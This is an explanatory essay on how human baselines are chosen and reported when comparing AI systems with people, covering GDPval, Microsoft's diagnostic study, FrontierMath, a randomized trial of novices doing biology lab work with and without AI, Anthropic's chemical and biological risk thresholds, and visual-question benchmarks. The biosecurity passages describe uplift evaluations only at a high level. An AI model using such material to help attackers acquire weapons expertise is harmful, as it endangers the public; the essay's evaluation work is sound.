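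Blind grading keeps a judge's opinions about AI from affecting the result, as long as the judge can't guess which work came from a model. This may be hard to guarantee, because layout or phrasing can reveal the source. The judges' knowledge also matters. In METR's experiment, maintainers and contractors graded proposed code changes. The maintainers' grades had correlations of 88 to 91% with each other, while the contractors' had correlations of only 50 to 60%. If judges disagree that much, their errors make it harder to distinguish good work from mediocre work.

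In the first results, from autumn 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Judges rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in just under 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

These figures count ties as successes, so an AI equal to the professionals would score above 50% if there were any ties. For example, if two equally good lawyers each won 40% of their comparisons and tied the other 20%, each would score 60%. The early score of 48% was therefore further below parity than it looks. The 83% is very probably above parity, since an AI equal to the professionals would need to tie about two-thirds of comparisons to score that high.

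By early 2026, judges in the occupations GDPval covers mostly liked the AI's work at least as much as an experienced colleague's. The human baseline was one professional's attempt at each task, so it is closer to a typical expert's work than to the best anyone could do. GDPval also compares speed and cost, where AI systems have an obvious advantage.

Each GDPval task comes with written instructions and any files it needs. Somebody has already worked out what the client wants and gathered the right documents, which can be much of the job. When a client leaves out an awkward fact, a solicitor has to notice the gap and ask about it. A 90% score on GDPval would be strong evidence that AI can draft a solicitor's documents, but much weaker evidence that it can run her practice.

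### Which doctors did Microsoft's system beat?

The definition of the occupation matters even more in medicine, because doctors specialise. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate possible diagnoses.

Microsoft compared its MAI-DxO system with physicians on two sets of cases. The first came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which tends to publish unusual or hard-to-diagnose cases. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of them correctly, and physicians 36%. The second set contained more typical cases from emergency departments. The system scored 80% on these and physicians 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

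The physicians were generalists. The Chinese technology site IT之家 points out in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) that specialists or teams from several disciplines would normally handle cases as complex as those in the journal, and that the study included no such specialists. A family doctor who suspected a rare neurological disease would refer the patient to a neurologist. The 36% shows how often generalists would solve these cases if they couldn't refer patients, as they normally can.

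There are still good reasons to test generalists. They are usually the first doctors a patient sees, and a patient with a rare disease may go undiagnosed for years if none of them suspects it. The journal's cases also come from many branches of medicine, so no one specialist would be the right comparison for all of them. Microsoft could have matched each case to a suitable specialist, as GPQA matched questions to scientists, but this would have required deciding in advance which specialty the case belonged to, which is part of the diagnosis.

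The tools physicians could use also changed between versions of the study. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* describes the version that Microsoft released in 2025, with 304 cases from the journal and 21 American and British generalists. The generalists could not use search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI, and they got 19.9% right, while the system got 85%. In the *Science* study, physicians could consult reference materials. The system went from more than four times as accurate as the physicians on the journal's cases to about 2.3 times as accurate, almost entirely because the physicians scored higher. We can't attribute the whole rise to the reference materials, since other details of the two studies may differ, but a baseline measured without them is clearly too low for a claim about ordinary practice.

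The emergency cases are more informative about everyday medicine. The physicians did better on them than on the journal's cases, as expected, but the system still scored 33 points higher. Emergency physicians would be the most natural comparison because they see such patients every day. They might well score higher than other generalists, but they would need to get 80% right to match the system.

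Both sets of cases were simulations, so a doctor could not watch how the patient walked or notice that he seemed frightened. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a study in a hospital. For now, the evidence strongly supports the headline claim of Revell (2026), *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, but nobody has tested whether the tool outperforms doctors in general.

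### One mathematics competition and several human scores

After testers have chosen the right professionals, they still have to turn many people's results into one number. The research group Epoch AI had to do this in 2025 for FrontierMath, its benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems. It invited about 40 subject experts and outstanding mathematics students to a competition. They worked in eight teams of four or five, with internet access, and had four and a half hours for 23 problems.

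| Who | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| Average team | 19% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini | 22% |
| Best team | about 26% |
| At least one of the eight teams | 35% |

o4-mini was a small model from early 2025, and far stronger ones have replaced it, so the competition says little about AI today. It remains a good example of how the same results can support different headlines. The model was above the human level if that means the average team, and below it if it means the best team or all the teams together. No one measured the typical individual, who would presumably have solved fewer problems than a team.

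The pooled figure of 35% is the hardest to interpret because it counts a problem as solved if any of the eight teams got it right, even if the other seven gave wrong answers. In practice, colleagues who disagreed would have to work out which answer was correct. A fairer comparison with the pool would also give the AI eight attempts at each problem and count its best one.

The pooled score also depends on how many teams take part and how much their results overlap. If each team had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, the eight together would solve about 81% of them (1 − 0.81⁸). The actual figure was 35%, because the teams mostly solved the same problems. More teams would have raised the score, so it isn't a fixed measure of what humans can do. It is a reasonable standard for whether a problem is within human reach, but not for what an employer could expect from one team.

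### Average, best or team?

An employer deciding whether to replace a worker with an AI system needs to know how well the work would otherwise get done. The typical worker is therefore usually the right standard, but "typical" could mean the average or the median.

Suppose five bookkeepers make 2, 2, 3, 3 and 40 errors per thousand entries. Their average is 10 and their median is 3. An AI that makes 5 errors is better than the average but worse than four of the five bookkeepers. If the employer can identify the careless one, the AI should replace only him. If she can't, or if she is hiring from a similar pool without knowing people's records, the average is more useful than the median because it is the number of errors she should expect. It would still be false to claim that the AI is "better than most bookkeepers".

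An AI can replace many workers without meeting the standard set by the best one. The best tax adviser in a city can see only a few clients a day, so most people get someone else. A company can run thousands of copies of an AI system, so a system slightly better than the median adviser could improve the advice that half of the clients now get. Top performance matters more where one success is worth far more than many adequate attempts, as in drug discovery or mathematical research. A system that beats the average mathematician at routine problems may contribute nothing to a question that only three people in the world can tackle.

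When a team would normally do the work, the baseline should be a team. For the journal's cases, generalists would be able to refer the patient and specialists to confer, and the comparison would cover cost and delay as well as diagnosis. IT之家 reports that, according to Microsoft, MAI-DxO's diagnoses cost a half to a third as much as the doctors'. That doesn't establish whether it would also be cheaper than a team, but teams usually cost more than individuals, so a system slightly less accurate than a team could still be worth using where no team is available.

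All of these standards leave out the cost of checking the AI's work. METR's maintainers needed an average of 3.5 minutes to review a proposed code change. If a change would take a maintainer T minutes to write and the AI gets it right with probability p, using the AI first takes an expected

3.5 + (1 − p) × T

minutes of the maintainer's time, because she reviews every attempt and does the work herself when it fails. Ignoring the AI's own cost, this saves time only if p is greater than 3.5 / T. For a 20-minute issue, the AI has to succeed more than about 18% of the time. For a five-minute issue, it has to succeed more than 70% of the time. An AI that succeeds at half of both would save her 6.5 minutes on each long issue and cost her an extra minute on each short one.

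## When is a novice the right comparison?

A hospital choosing a diagnostic system compares it with doctors, but someone assessing whether the same system could help with a biological attack has to consider people with no training. Few people have the skills to make a dangerous pathogen, which protects everyone from those who want to make one but can't. An AI system that supplied the missing expertise would weaken that protection. The risk depends on how much the system adds to what an untrained person could already do.

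Testers can use three kinds of experiment to study how much an AI might help novices. They can give the AI and a group of novices the same test, which shows whether the AI knows more than they do. If it answers no better than a novice with a search engine, its advice probably won't add much. Testers can also compare the AI with experts, which shows how good its advice could be but not whether a novice could follow it. Or they can run an uplift study that randomly assigns novices to work with or without the AI, then count how many in each group succeed. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more capable to begin with.

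The simplest estimates from an uplift study are a difference and a ratio:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

risk ratio = success rate with AI / success rate without AI

If 10 of 100 novices succeed without the AI and 15 of 100 succeed with it, the uplift is 5 percentage points and the risk ratio is 1.5. Multiplying the uplift by the number of people who try gives the expected number of extra successes. The risk ratio is the factor by which successes increase.

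### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no experience of laboratory work came to a biology laboratory in Massachusetts. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked.

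Participants received safety training but no instruction in laboratory methods. They worked alone on five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence that modelled part of the work of producing a virus. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), an uplift of −1.4 percentage points and a risk ratio of 0.79. A difference of one person is no evidence that AI made participants worse. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter of what it would have been, or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%.

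The interval is wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Finding no significant difference is therefore much weaker evidence here than it would be in a trial where half the participants had succeeded.

The secondary results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell culture task, which involved keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks and two versions of the sample, so one significant result could easily be due to chance.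 The AI group also completed this task about six days sooner.

Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps, and at 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. A participant who gets far in a task counts at every step along the way, so these are not 21 separate pieces of evidence. When the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Together, the findings suggest a modest benefit and make a very large one unlikely.

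That conclusion applies to the models of mid-2025. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and gained access to GPT-5 for the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. The trial can't show what novices could do with later models such as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic tested in 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

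### Why an expert adviser may not make an expert

By the time of the trial, leading models already outscored experts on written biology tests, including tests of planning experiments and working out why one had failed. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly because of those scores. The test scores and the trial's result can both be right, because the tests measured the quality of the models' answers and the trial measured what beginners did with them.

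On a written test, an expert has worded the question precisely and a marker checks the answer. A novice using a model has to work out what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer. In the trial, models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for some tasks but often got technical details wrong for another. A specialist would probably have noticed more of those errors.

A beginner may also be limited by hands-on skill rather than knowledge. Suppose that half of all novices find a workable plan without AI and 90% find one with it, but only one in ten can carry out a workable plan. AI then raises their overall success rate only from 5% to 9%, despite helping greatly with planning. In a group of 76, that is about four people compared with seven, a difference the trial could easily have missed. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single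 AI model, which makes sense if they mostly needed to see how to do things.

The participants may also not have got the most out of the models. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. But people who used AI more did no better at cell culture, so encouraging heavier use might not have changed much.

The trial also shows why novice performance should be measured rather than guessed. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of novices would complete the core sequence without AI and 27% with it, and both figures were far too high. By contrast, Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to find cell culture hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the group without AI managed it.

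### Novices and specialists in safety thresholds

AI companies' safety frameworks set out which capabilities would call for stronger protections, and they often mention a particular kind of person. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns known weapons, and a model reaches it if it can give significant help to people "with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)". OpenAI has also treated the ability to help a malicious novice with such weapons as high risk, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)*.

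The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons and compares the model with leading experts. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. The policy describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. With the model, this team could do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred "world-leading specialists".

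The lower threshold is therefore a claim about uplift, which a trial with students can help to test. Hong and colleagues' participants were a reasonable match for that threshold, since 81% were undergraduates and about four-fifths came from science and technology fields. No result from students could settle the higher threshold, which is a claim about replacing an expert. The same policy uses a third group, Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, to judge whether AI has automated AI research.

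During 2026, Anthropic repeatedly judged that its best models had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one, though it became less sure about the higher one. In June, it called its decision on Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Such help falls between the two thresholds, because a model can help a skilled team a lot without replacing a specialist the team lacks.

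On 1 September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 said that the model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and that these limited its ability to stand in for scarce experts. MCNAIR reviewed the Mythos 5.1 decision and found that it rested mostly on tests with human experts and non-experts, in which the models failed to supply strategic judgement and expert-level ideas.

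The decision on Mythos 5.2 in November had a similar basis. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used the model on two demanding research problems. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in the allotted 16 hours without it. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how new its ideas were.

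Graders and participants estimated the time savings by judging what would have happened without the AI. Hong and colleagues' trial gives some reason to distrust such estimates. Between its second and eighth weeks, the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while the people who had it became less convinced that it did. The low feasibility scores are better evidence about CB-2, because they relate directly to whether the model could replace a specialist.

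Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, but asked what score would have counted as crossing it and doubted that this method would catch a sudden jump in advance. Both complaints seem fair. A team of experts can show where a model fails today, but a small improvement in the model's judgement might remove several of those failures at once.

The null result in Hong and colleagues' trial is compatible with Anthropic's view that these models have reached the lower threshold. The models are about a year newer than the ones tested, and the trial could not rule out a large effect even for those older models. A company that waited for a statistically significant result before adding safeguards would be accepting a lot of risk in the meantime.

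### When the people and the baseline both change

An uplift estimate can go out of date even if the model stays the same. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners, in fields such as biology, cybersecurity and education, who had run uplift studies or were running them in summer 2025. Only one was from an AI company, so the interviews may miss problems that arise mainly inside such companies.

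The practitioners found it hard to decide what the control group should be allowed to use. Some studies allowed only internet search, while others gave people access to human experts or other software. Search engines now often show AI answers, which Hong and colleagues had to block. As AI becomes part of ordinary tools, a person without it becomes a less realistic comparison, but giving the control group last year's AI changes what the study measures.

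Suppose that 5% of novices succeed at a task without AI, and each year's models multiply the success rate by 1.5. After three years, about 17% succeed. If every study gives its control group the previous year's model, each reports the same 1.5-fold increase, and nobody sees that the success rate has more than tripled. One practitioner called this a "boiling frog" problem.

A developer deciding whether to release a model has good reason to use the newer baseline, since a release adds little danger if an equally capable model is already free to download. A government deciding how closely to guard laboratory supplies needs to know how much the danger has changed in total since before AI. Anthropic's higher threshold fixes the baseline at what the team could have done with only the best AI models of 2023. This makes judgements comparable from year to year, though it will get harder to find out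 what such a team could have done as fewer people work with only those models.

Users' skills change too. A practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner might gain little from AI now but succeed with the same tool after six months of learning to use it. Another complained that people confuse how well users do with a model today with how well they will do in a few years if the developer releases it. A trial measures only how well they do today. How well they will do later matters more for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw it once users have become more skilled.

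Researchers can partly allow for this by measuring participants' skill with AI, training them first, or balancing skill across groups. They could also recruit some daily AI users, whose results might roughly indicate what others will manage later. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that earlier experience with AI changed its effect on cell culture, but their sample was too small to rule out a difference.

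The model can also change during a study. One practitioner noticed that a model refused more requests after an update, and the team could no longer use the earlier version. A study that spans such an update measures the effect of access to a changing product. People in the control group may also break the rules by using AI, which would tend to hide any benefit, though only 4 of the 76 people in Hong and colleagues' internet group reported doing so. Researchers can rerun a multiple-choice benchmark on a new model in an afternoon, but an uplift study needs new participants every time. Hong and colleagues' results appeared six months after the trial ended.

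### What developers should report

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard from August 2025, deals mainly with benchmarks that an AI takes alone. It treats experts as the most informative human baseline for many of these tests. A written test measures the quality of the AI's advice, so experts' answers are a sensible standard even when the worry is about novices.

Under the standard, developers should report how many people they tested, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and their scores with a measure of uncertainty. They should also report how much time people had, what resources they could use, and any difference between their test and the AI's. For full credit, developers have to explain how they motivated people to do well. If participants hardly try, the baseline will be too low and the AI will look more dangerous than it is. An uplift study has the same weakness if the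 group without AI gives up early.

A developer might leave out the human baseline because the test is too expensive or unsafe for people to take, or because AI models already score so far above experts that the comparison would be uninformative. Under the standard, these reasons are acceptable if the developer offers another way to interpret the score. One option is to show that the model does worse than a more capable one already in use, but this can fail in the same way as the moving control group, because each new model looks acceptable next to the last. Another is to ask a panel of experts which scores would be worrying. The panel can judge the content of an answer, but the failed forecasts for Hong and colleagues' trial suggest that it would be less reliable at predicting what a novice could do with that answer.

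*STREAM (ChemBio)* also asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion and, for full credit, whether they registered this interpretation in advance. That would answer Mowshowitz's question about Mythos 5.2. In the standard's example, an imaginary developer lists a novice uplift of at least 30 percentage points among its signs of elevated concern. To meet that threshold, the success rate for the core sequence in Hong and colleagues' trial would have to rise from 6.6% to almost 37%. An AI that tripled the rate to 20% would fall well short.

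## How much do test conditions change the human score?

The same people can get very different scores on the same questions, depending on how long they have, what the testers tell them and which tools they may use. To set a baseline, testers therefore have to choose and report these conditions, as well as choose the group of people.

### Four ways of looking at the same pictures

*HumanVQA* audited 101 visual benchmarks and found only one that stated a time limit for the people tested. Only one gave the screen resolution, and more than a quarter reported a human score without the number of people tested. The original tests may still have been careful, but the reports don't give enough detail to tell.

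The study, from November 2026, also measured how much such details matter. The researchers took 96 questions about images from each of ten benchmarks and reduced each question to two answer options. Of the 153 participants, 100 worked online, 20 came to a laboratory and 33 took a follow-up test with the original answer options. Some images stayed on screen for 80 milliseconds, long enough to get the gist of a scene but usually too short to move the eyes, and others stayed until the participant moved on. The question came either before or after the image.

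| Condition | Time with the image | Question first appears | Accuracy of the 100 online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% |
| Cued glimpse | 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7% |
| Free viewing | Unlimited | After the image | 75.8% |
| Guided search | Unlimited | Before the image | 81.0% |

Seeing the question first raised people's scores by 5.2 points when they could look for as long as they liked, but by only 1.8 points when they got just a glimpse, presumably because knowing what to look for helps little without time to look. On one benchmark, scores after a glimpse and scores with guided search differed by 24 points.

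The researchers gave the same questions to 20 models. Thirteen beat the people who saw the images only briefly, but only six beat the people doing a guided search. Seven models were therefore above or below "human level" depending on how the people had viewed the images. This probably overstates the problem for ordinary benchmarks, because few testers would measure a human baseline by showing each image for 80 milliseconds. The 5.2-point gap between free viewing and guided search is more realistic, and it is still enough to reverse a close comparison.

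*HumanVQA* recommends guided search as the standard condition because most current models also get the question together with the image. Participants couldn't zoom in, so their scores are not a ceiling on what people can do. This may also explain why people in the guided search condition got only 60.6% on V*, a benchmark that asks about small details in large images. The published human score is 98.95%, and guessing would get 50%. On one V* question, 13 of 14 models of the most common kind were right, while no more than two of five people were right in any condition.

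The human scores on two other benchmarks were 2 and 13 points below the published ones. The researchers caution that these comparisons are approximate, because the published scores cover every question in its original format and were meant only to show that people could do the tasks. The lower scores therefore don't show that the published ones were wrong. But a model that scored 80% on V* would be far below people by the published score and far above them by the new one.

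Part of a raw score also comes from guessing. On 192 questions that people answered in both formats, accuracy under guided search fell from 73.6% with two options to 57.8% with the original two to five. Suppose that people know the answer to a share k of the questions and guess the rest:

score = k + (1 − k) × chance

k is 47% when chance is 50%, and 44% when chance is about 25%. People seem to have known almost the same share of answers in both formats, although their raw score dropped by 16 points. Comparing a human score from a two-option test with a model's score on the original version would overstate how well people did relative to the model.

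### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the underlying knowledge or ability. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that researchers comparing people with machines had neglected this distinction. For example, a baby who keeps dropping a toy will still stare at one that floats in mid-air, which suggests that the baby understands gravity but has clumsy hands.

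Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees may have vocal tracts unsuited to English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar. His failure to learn it is much better evidence about chimpanzees and language than their failure to speak.

Firestone suggested three ways to make a comparison "species-fair": put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. For example, an image-recognition system had labelled a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle". No person would say that unprompted, but the system had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from labels such as "crossword puzzle", "bagel" and "school bus", the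 people agreed with the system more often than chance would predict. The 80-millisecond glimpse is a similar limit, and makes more sense as a way to study how models process images than as a standard for them to beat.

Unequal practice can reverse the result of a comparison between people and models. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe a dispute over nested sentences such as "The boys that the teacher whom the parents trust praises are happy." In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. Andrew Lampinen repeated the test in 2023 with a few examples in the prompt. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with more layers of nesting than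 the people had seen.

The examples may have taught the models a pattern instead of just explaining the task. Training could have done the same for the people, so a fair test would give examples to both or to neither. Lampinen's result seems to be good evidence against the claim that those models couldn't handle nested grammar. It is weaker evidence that they were better at it than people, because a few examples in a prompt are hard to equate with a training session.

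The answer format can also hide an ability. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 open models of the time on the same material in more and less demanding formats. In a grammar test, they asked each model which of two sentences was more correct, and separately checked which sentence it gave a higher probability. The models generally did better on the probability check, because a model could have learned the grammar without being able to answer a question about it.

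The gap tended to be largest in the smallest models, though not in every model family, and the trend was not statistically significant on one of the four tasks. Tests of a single model at ten points in its training showed the same pattern, with abilities appearing earlier in the less demanding format. Similarly, babies look towards an object when someone names it at six to nine months, long before they can say the word. Giving everyone an identical format is therefore not always fair, because a toddler or a small model may fail on an incidental demand that an adult meets easily.

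Testers may disagree about which demands are incidental to the ability being tested. In 2023, Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat the average person at analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb's team replied that the new version required counting positions in the alphabet, which models did badly without a tool for running code. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can glance back at the alphabet on the page. It seems reasonable to let a model use a program to count when testing whether it can recognize an analogy, but an employer who needs the whole task done without tools has no reason to excuse the failure.

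### Practice, effort and tools

Several of these problems affected early "superhuman" claims about language. *SuperGLUE* (2019) introduced language-understanding tasks on which machines started nearly 20 points behind people. By 2023, the human baseline had dropped to eighth place on the leaderboard. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined where the human scores came from.

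On most of the tasks, people had answered only a sample of the questions that the machines answered. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the sample was 100 questions, about 3% of the test. People scored 89.0% and the best of the leading systems 92.4%. The standard error of the human score is

√(0.89 × 0.11 / 100) ≈ 0.031

or 3.1 points, so the machine's lead of 3.4 points could easily have been luck in which 100 questions the people got.

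Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others, and one report didn't give it. Low pay gives people good reason to hurry. On SQuAD, a reading test from the same period, the testers told people to spend about 24 seconds on each question. They marked each person's answer against other people's, so someone who highlighted "in 1889" could lose credit because the others had highlighted "1889". One answer key accepted "mass of the object" and rejected "the object's mass". People who have seen only a few examples can't learn a dataset's quirks the way a machine sometimes can from its training examples.

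Declerck and colleagues argue that such conditions held people back and helped machines. Low pay and faulty answer keys did, but other choices raised the human score. For six of the tasks, the testers trained workers on 30 examples, admitted only those who scored at or above the median, and took the majority answer of five people. If each person is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of five is right 94% of the time. The real gain is smaller because people tend to miss the same questions, but the score is still that of a panel, not a typical person. Declerck and colleagues show that nobody knew whether those systems were better than people, and accept that they couldn't claim the opposite either.

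AI models may also have had practice. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) estimates that 13.8% of the questions in MMLU, a long multiple-choice exam, are contaminated, meaning that models may have seen them in training. Rewording the questions lowered six models' accuracy by 7 points on average, and by almost 20 in law. Some of the drop may have occurred because the new wording was harder, which the testers could check by giving both versions to people.

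Testers often deal with poor effort by excluding participants. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) set rules about effort and comprehension in advance, and kept 254 of 420 people in one experiment and 293 of 420 in another. Such rules can change a baseline a lot. If the 254 averaged 80% on some test and the other 166 averaged 50%, the average for everyone would be 68%. The 80% figure describes people who understand the task and try, which is usually what a tester wants to know. But some of those excluded may have tried hard and found the instructions difficult, and leaving them out makes people in general look more able than they are.

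Fatigue is harder to exclude. Each session of *HumanVQA* had 240 questions and a limit of 140 minutes. About a fifth of the people who started online didn't finish in time and were left out. *HumanVQA* varied the order of the conditions between participants, so tiredness shouldn't favour one condition over another, but it may have lowered all four scores, whereas a model can start each question afresh. Reporting people's accuracy separately for the beginning and end of a session would show how much of their disadvantage comes from fatigue.

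Access to tools can matter more than any of this. In Microsoft's 2026 study of medical diagnosis, physicians who could use textbooks and web search got 36% of the hardest cases right. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that physicians without these tools got only 22%. Microsoft's system easily beat both groups, but its lead looks much larger against the physicians without tools. Models' scores are just as sensitive to test conditions, as the two setups for ARC-AGI-3 showed.

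Two benchmarks from November 2026 made opposite choices about tools. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of tasks that people find easy, barred calculators, web search, code and even copy-and-paste, to match the conditions for the models. Four people tried each of 315 questions and averaged 80.3%. *Humanity's First Exam* then removed every question that fewer than three of the four had solved, along with others, and the average on the remaining 136 was 90.8%. That rule guaranteed an average of at least 75%. Four new people would probably score a little lower, because some questions were kept only because of lucky answers.

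*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build working AI agents for businesses, let its two human participants use Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, for about four hours per task. On three tasks, the AI system did no better than either person. This comparison is sensible for a company deciding whether it still needs an engineer, because the engineer would use such an assistant at work. But it can't show what people could do alone, and the human score will rise whenever the assistant improves.

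### When participants secretly use AI

Participants may also use AI when the testers think they are working alone. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) surveyed 250 people online about drones. They recorded copying and pasting, and flagged anyone who copied questions and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted to using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment site popular with academics, and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

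These are suspicions, since some people may have written their own answers in another program and pasted them in. The threshold also matters. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that 45% of participants in one study copied or pasted, but a single paste can be innocent. Even so, the gap between the two sites is too large to ignore. The non-specialists who took MMLU came from Mechanical Turk in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Testers who recruited a similar group there today might get answers written largely by AI.

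If a share c of the participants submit an AI's answers, then

measured score = (1 − c) × people's own score + c × AI's score

Suppose people would score 60% on their own and the AI scores 90%. If 8% of participants submit the AI's answers, the human baseline rises only slightly, to 62.4%. If 83.7% do, it rises to 85.1%, and the AI's 30-point lead appears to be only about 5 points. On a task where the AI does worse than people, the same cheating would lower the human baseline, so in both cases people and AI would look more alike than they are.

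Real cheating may not follow the formula. Xu and Malkin's survey included a reading-comprehension question that leading chatbots answered correctly. Only 67.4% of the suspected AI users got it right, compared with 90.9% of the other respondents. Xu and Malkin think some people pasted in AI answers to the open questions and clicked through the multiple-choice ones without reading. If so, cheating could make a multiple-choice baseline too low even on a test that AI does well on.

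Attempts to stop online participants from using AI work only partly. Xu and Malkin suspected AI use in none of the 50 people on Prolific they asked not to use it and in four of the 50 they didn't ask, a difference small enough to be chance. Blocking copy-and-paste on Mechanical Turk lowered suspected AI use, but it was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of the responses were now useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Checking completion times wouldn't have caught the suspected users, who if anything took longer than the others. AI agents that fill in surveys by themselves may be easier to catch for now, because the ones Xu and Malkin tried often identified themselves as AI in response to a survey question.

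Recent studies of people and models have dealt with possible AI-written answers from participants in different ways. *AlienBench* (2026) dropped two responses whose formatting looked like a chatbot's. *Just Be Human* (2026) excluded 86 of 1,000 Prolific participants for reasons such as failed attention checks, but could not rule out AI-written answers among the rest. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) measured how closely each participant's answers matched those of two models. If many participants had been bots, they should have formed a separate cluster with very high agreement, but none appeared. This check helps detect widespread cheating, but a handful of AI users would probably not form a visible cluster. Watching people take the test in person is safer, though it costs more and limits who can take part.

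### What a baseline report should contain

According to Romero and colleagues' summary, a 2025 review of human baselines found that small samples and convenience samples (people who were easy to recruit) were common. It also found that people and models often answered different sets of questions and that reports left out the uncertainty in the scores. Better reporting would let readers see how small a sample was, though it wouldn't fix the problem.

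A usable report can be short. An invented one for a test of reading patients' charts might say:

*Sixty hospital nurses with at least three years' experience, recruited through two hospitals and paid $45 an hour, answered the same 200 questions as the AI. They took the test in person, in two sessions of 90 minutes, after ten practice questions with feedback. The AI received the same ten examples. Both could use a calculator and a drug reference but not the internet or other AI. We excluded three further nurses who left early. The average nurse scored 78%, with a standard deviation of 12 points and a 95% confidence interval of 75% to 81%. The AI scored 80%.*

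Every detail here could change the conclusion. The interval is based on a standard error of 12/√60, or about 1.5 points, and shows that the AI is roughly level with the average nurse. A reader who knows that nurses normally look things up online can tell that 78% may understate how well they score in ordinary work. For a visual test, *HumanVQA* would add the viewing time, when the question appeared, the size and resolution of the image, and whether people could zoom in. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers who test for dangerous capabilities for much of the same information.

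Declerck and colleagues also want testers to publish each person's answers. With those, anyone could work out how the best nurse did, what a majority vote of five would have scored, and whether the nurses and the AI missed the same questions, none of which can be learned from the nurses' average. They could also correct the baseline if the answer key later turned out to be wrong on a question, without retesting the sixty nurses.

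## Can all human groups be placed on one scale?

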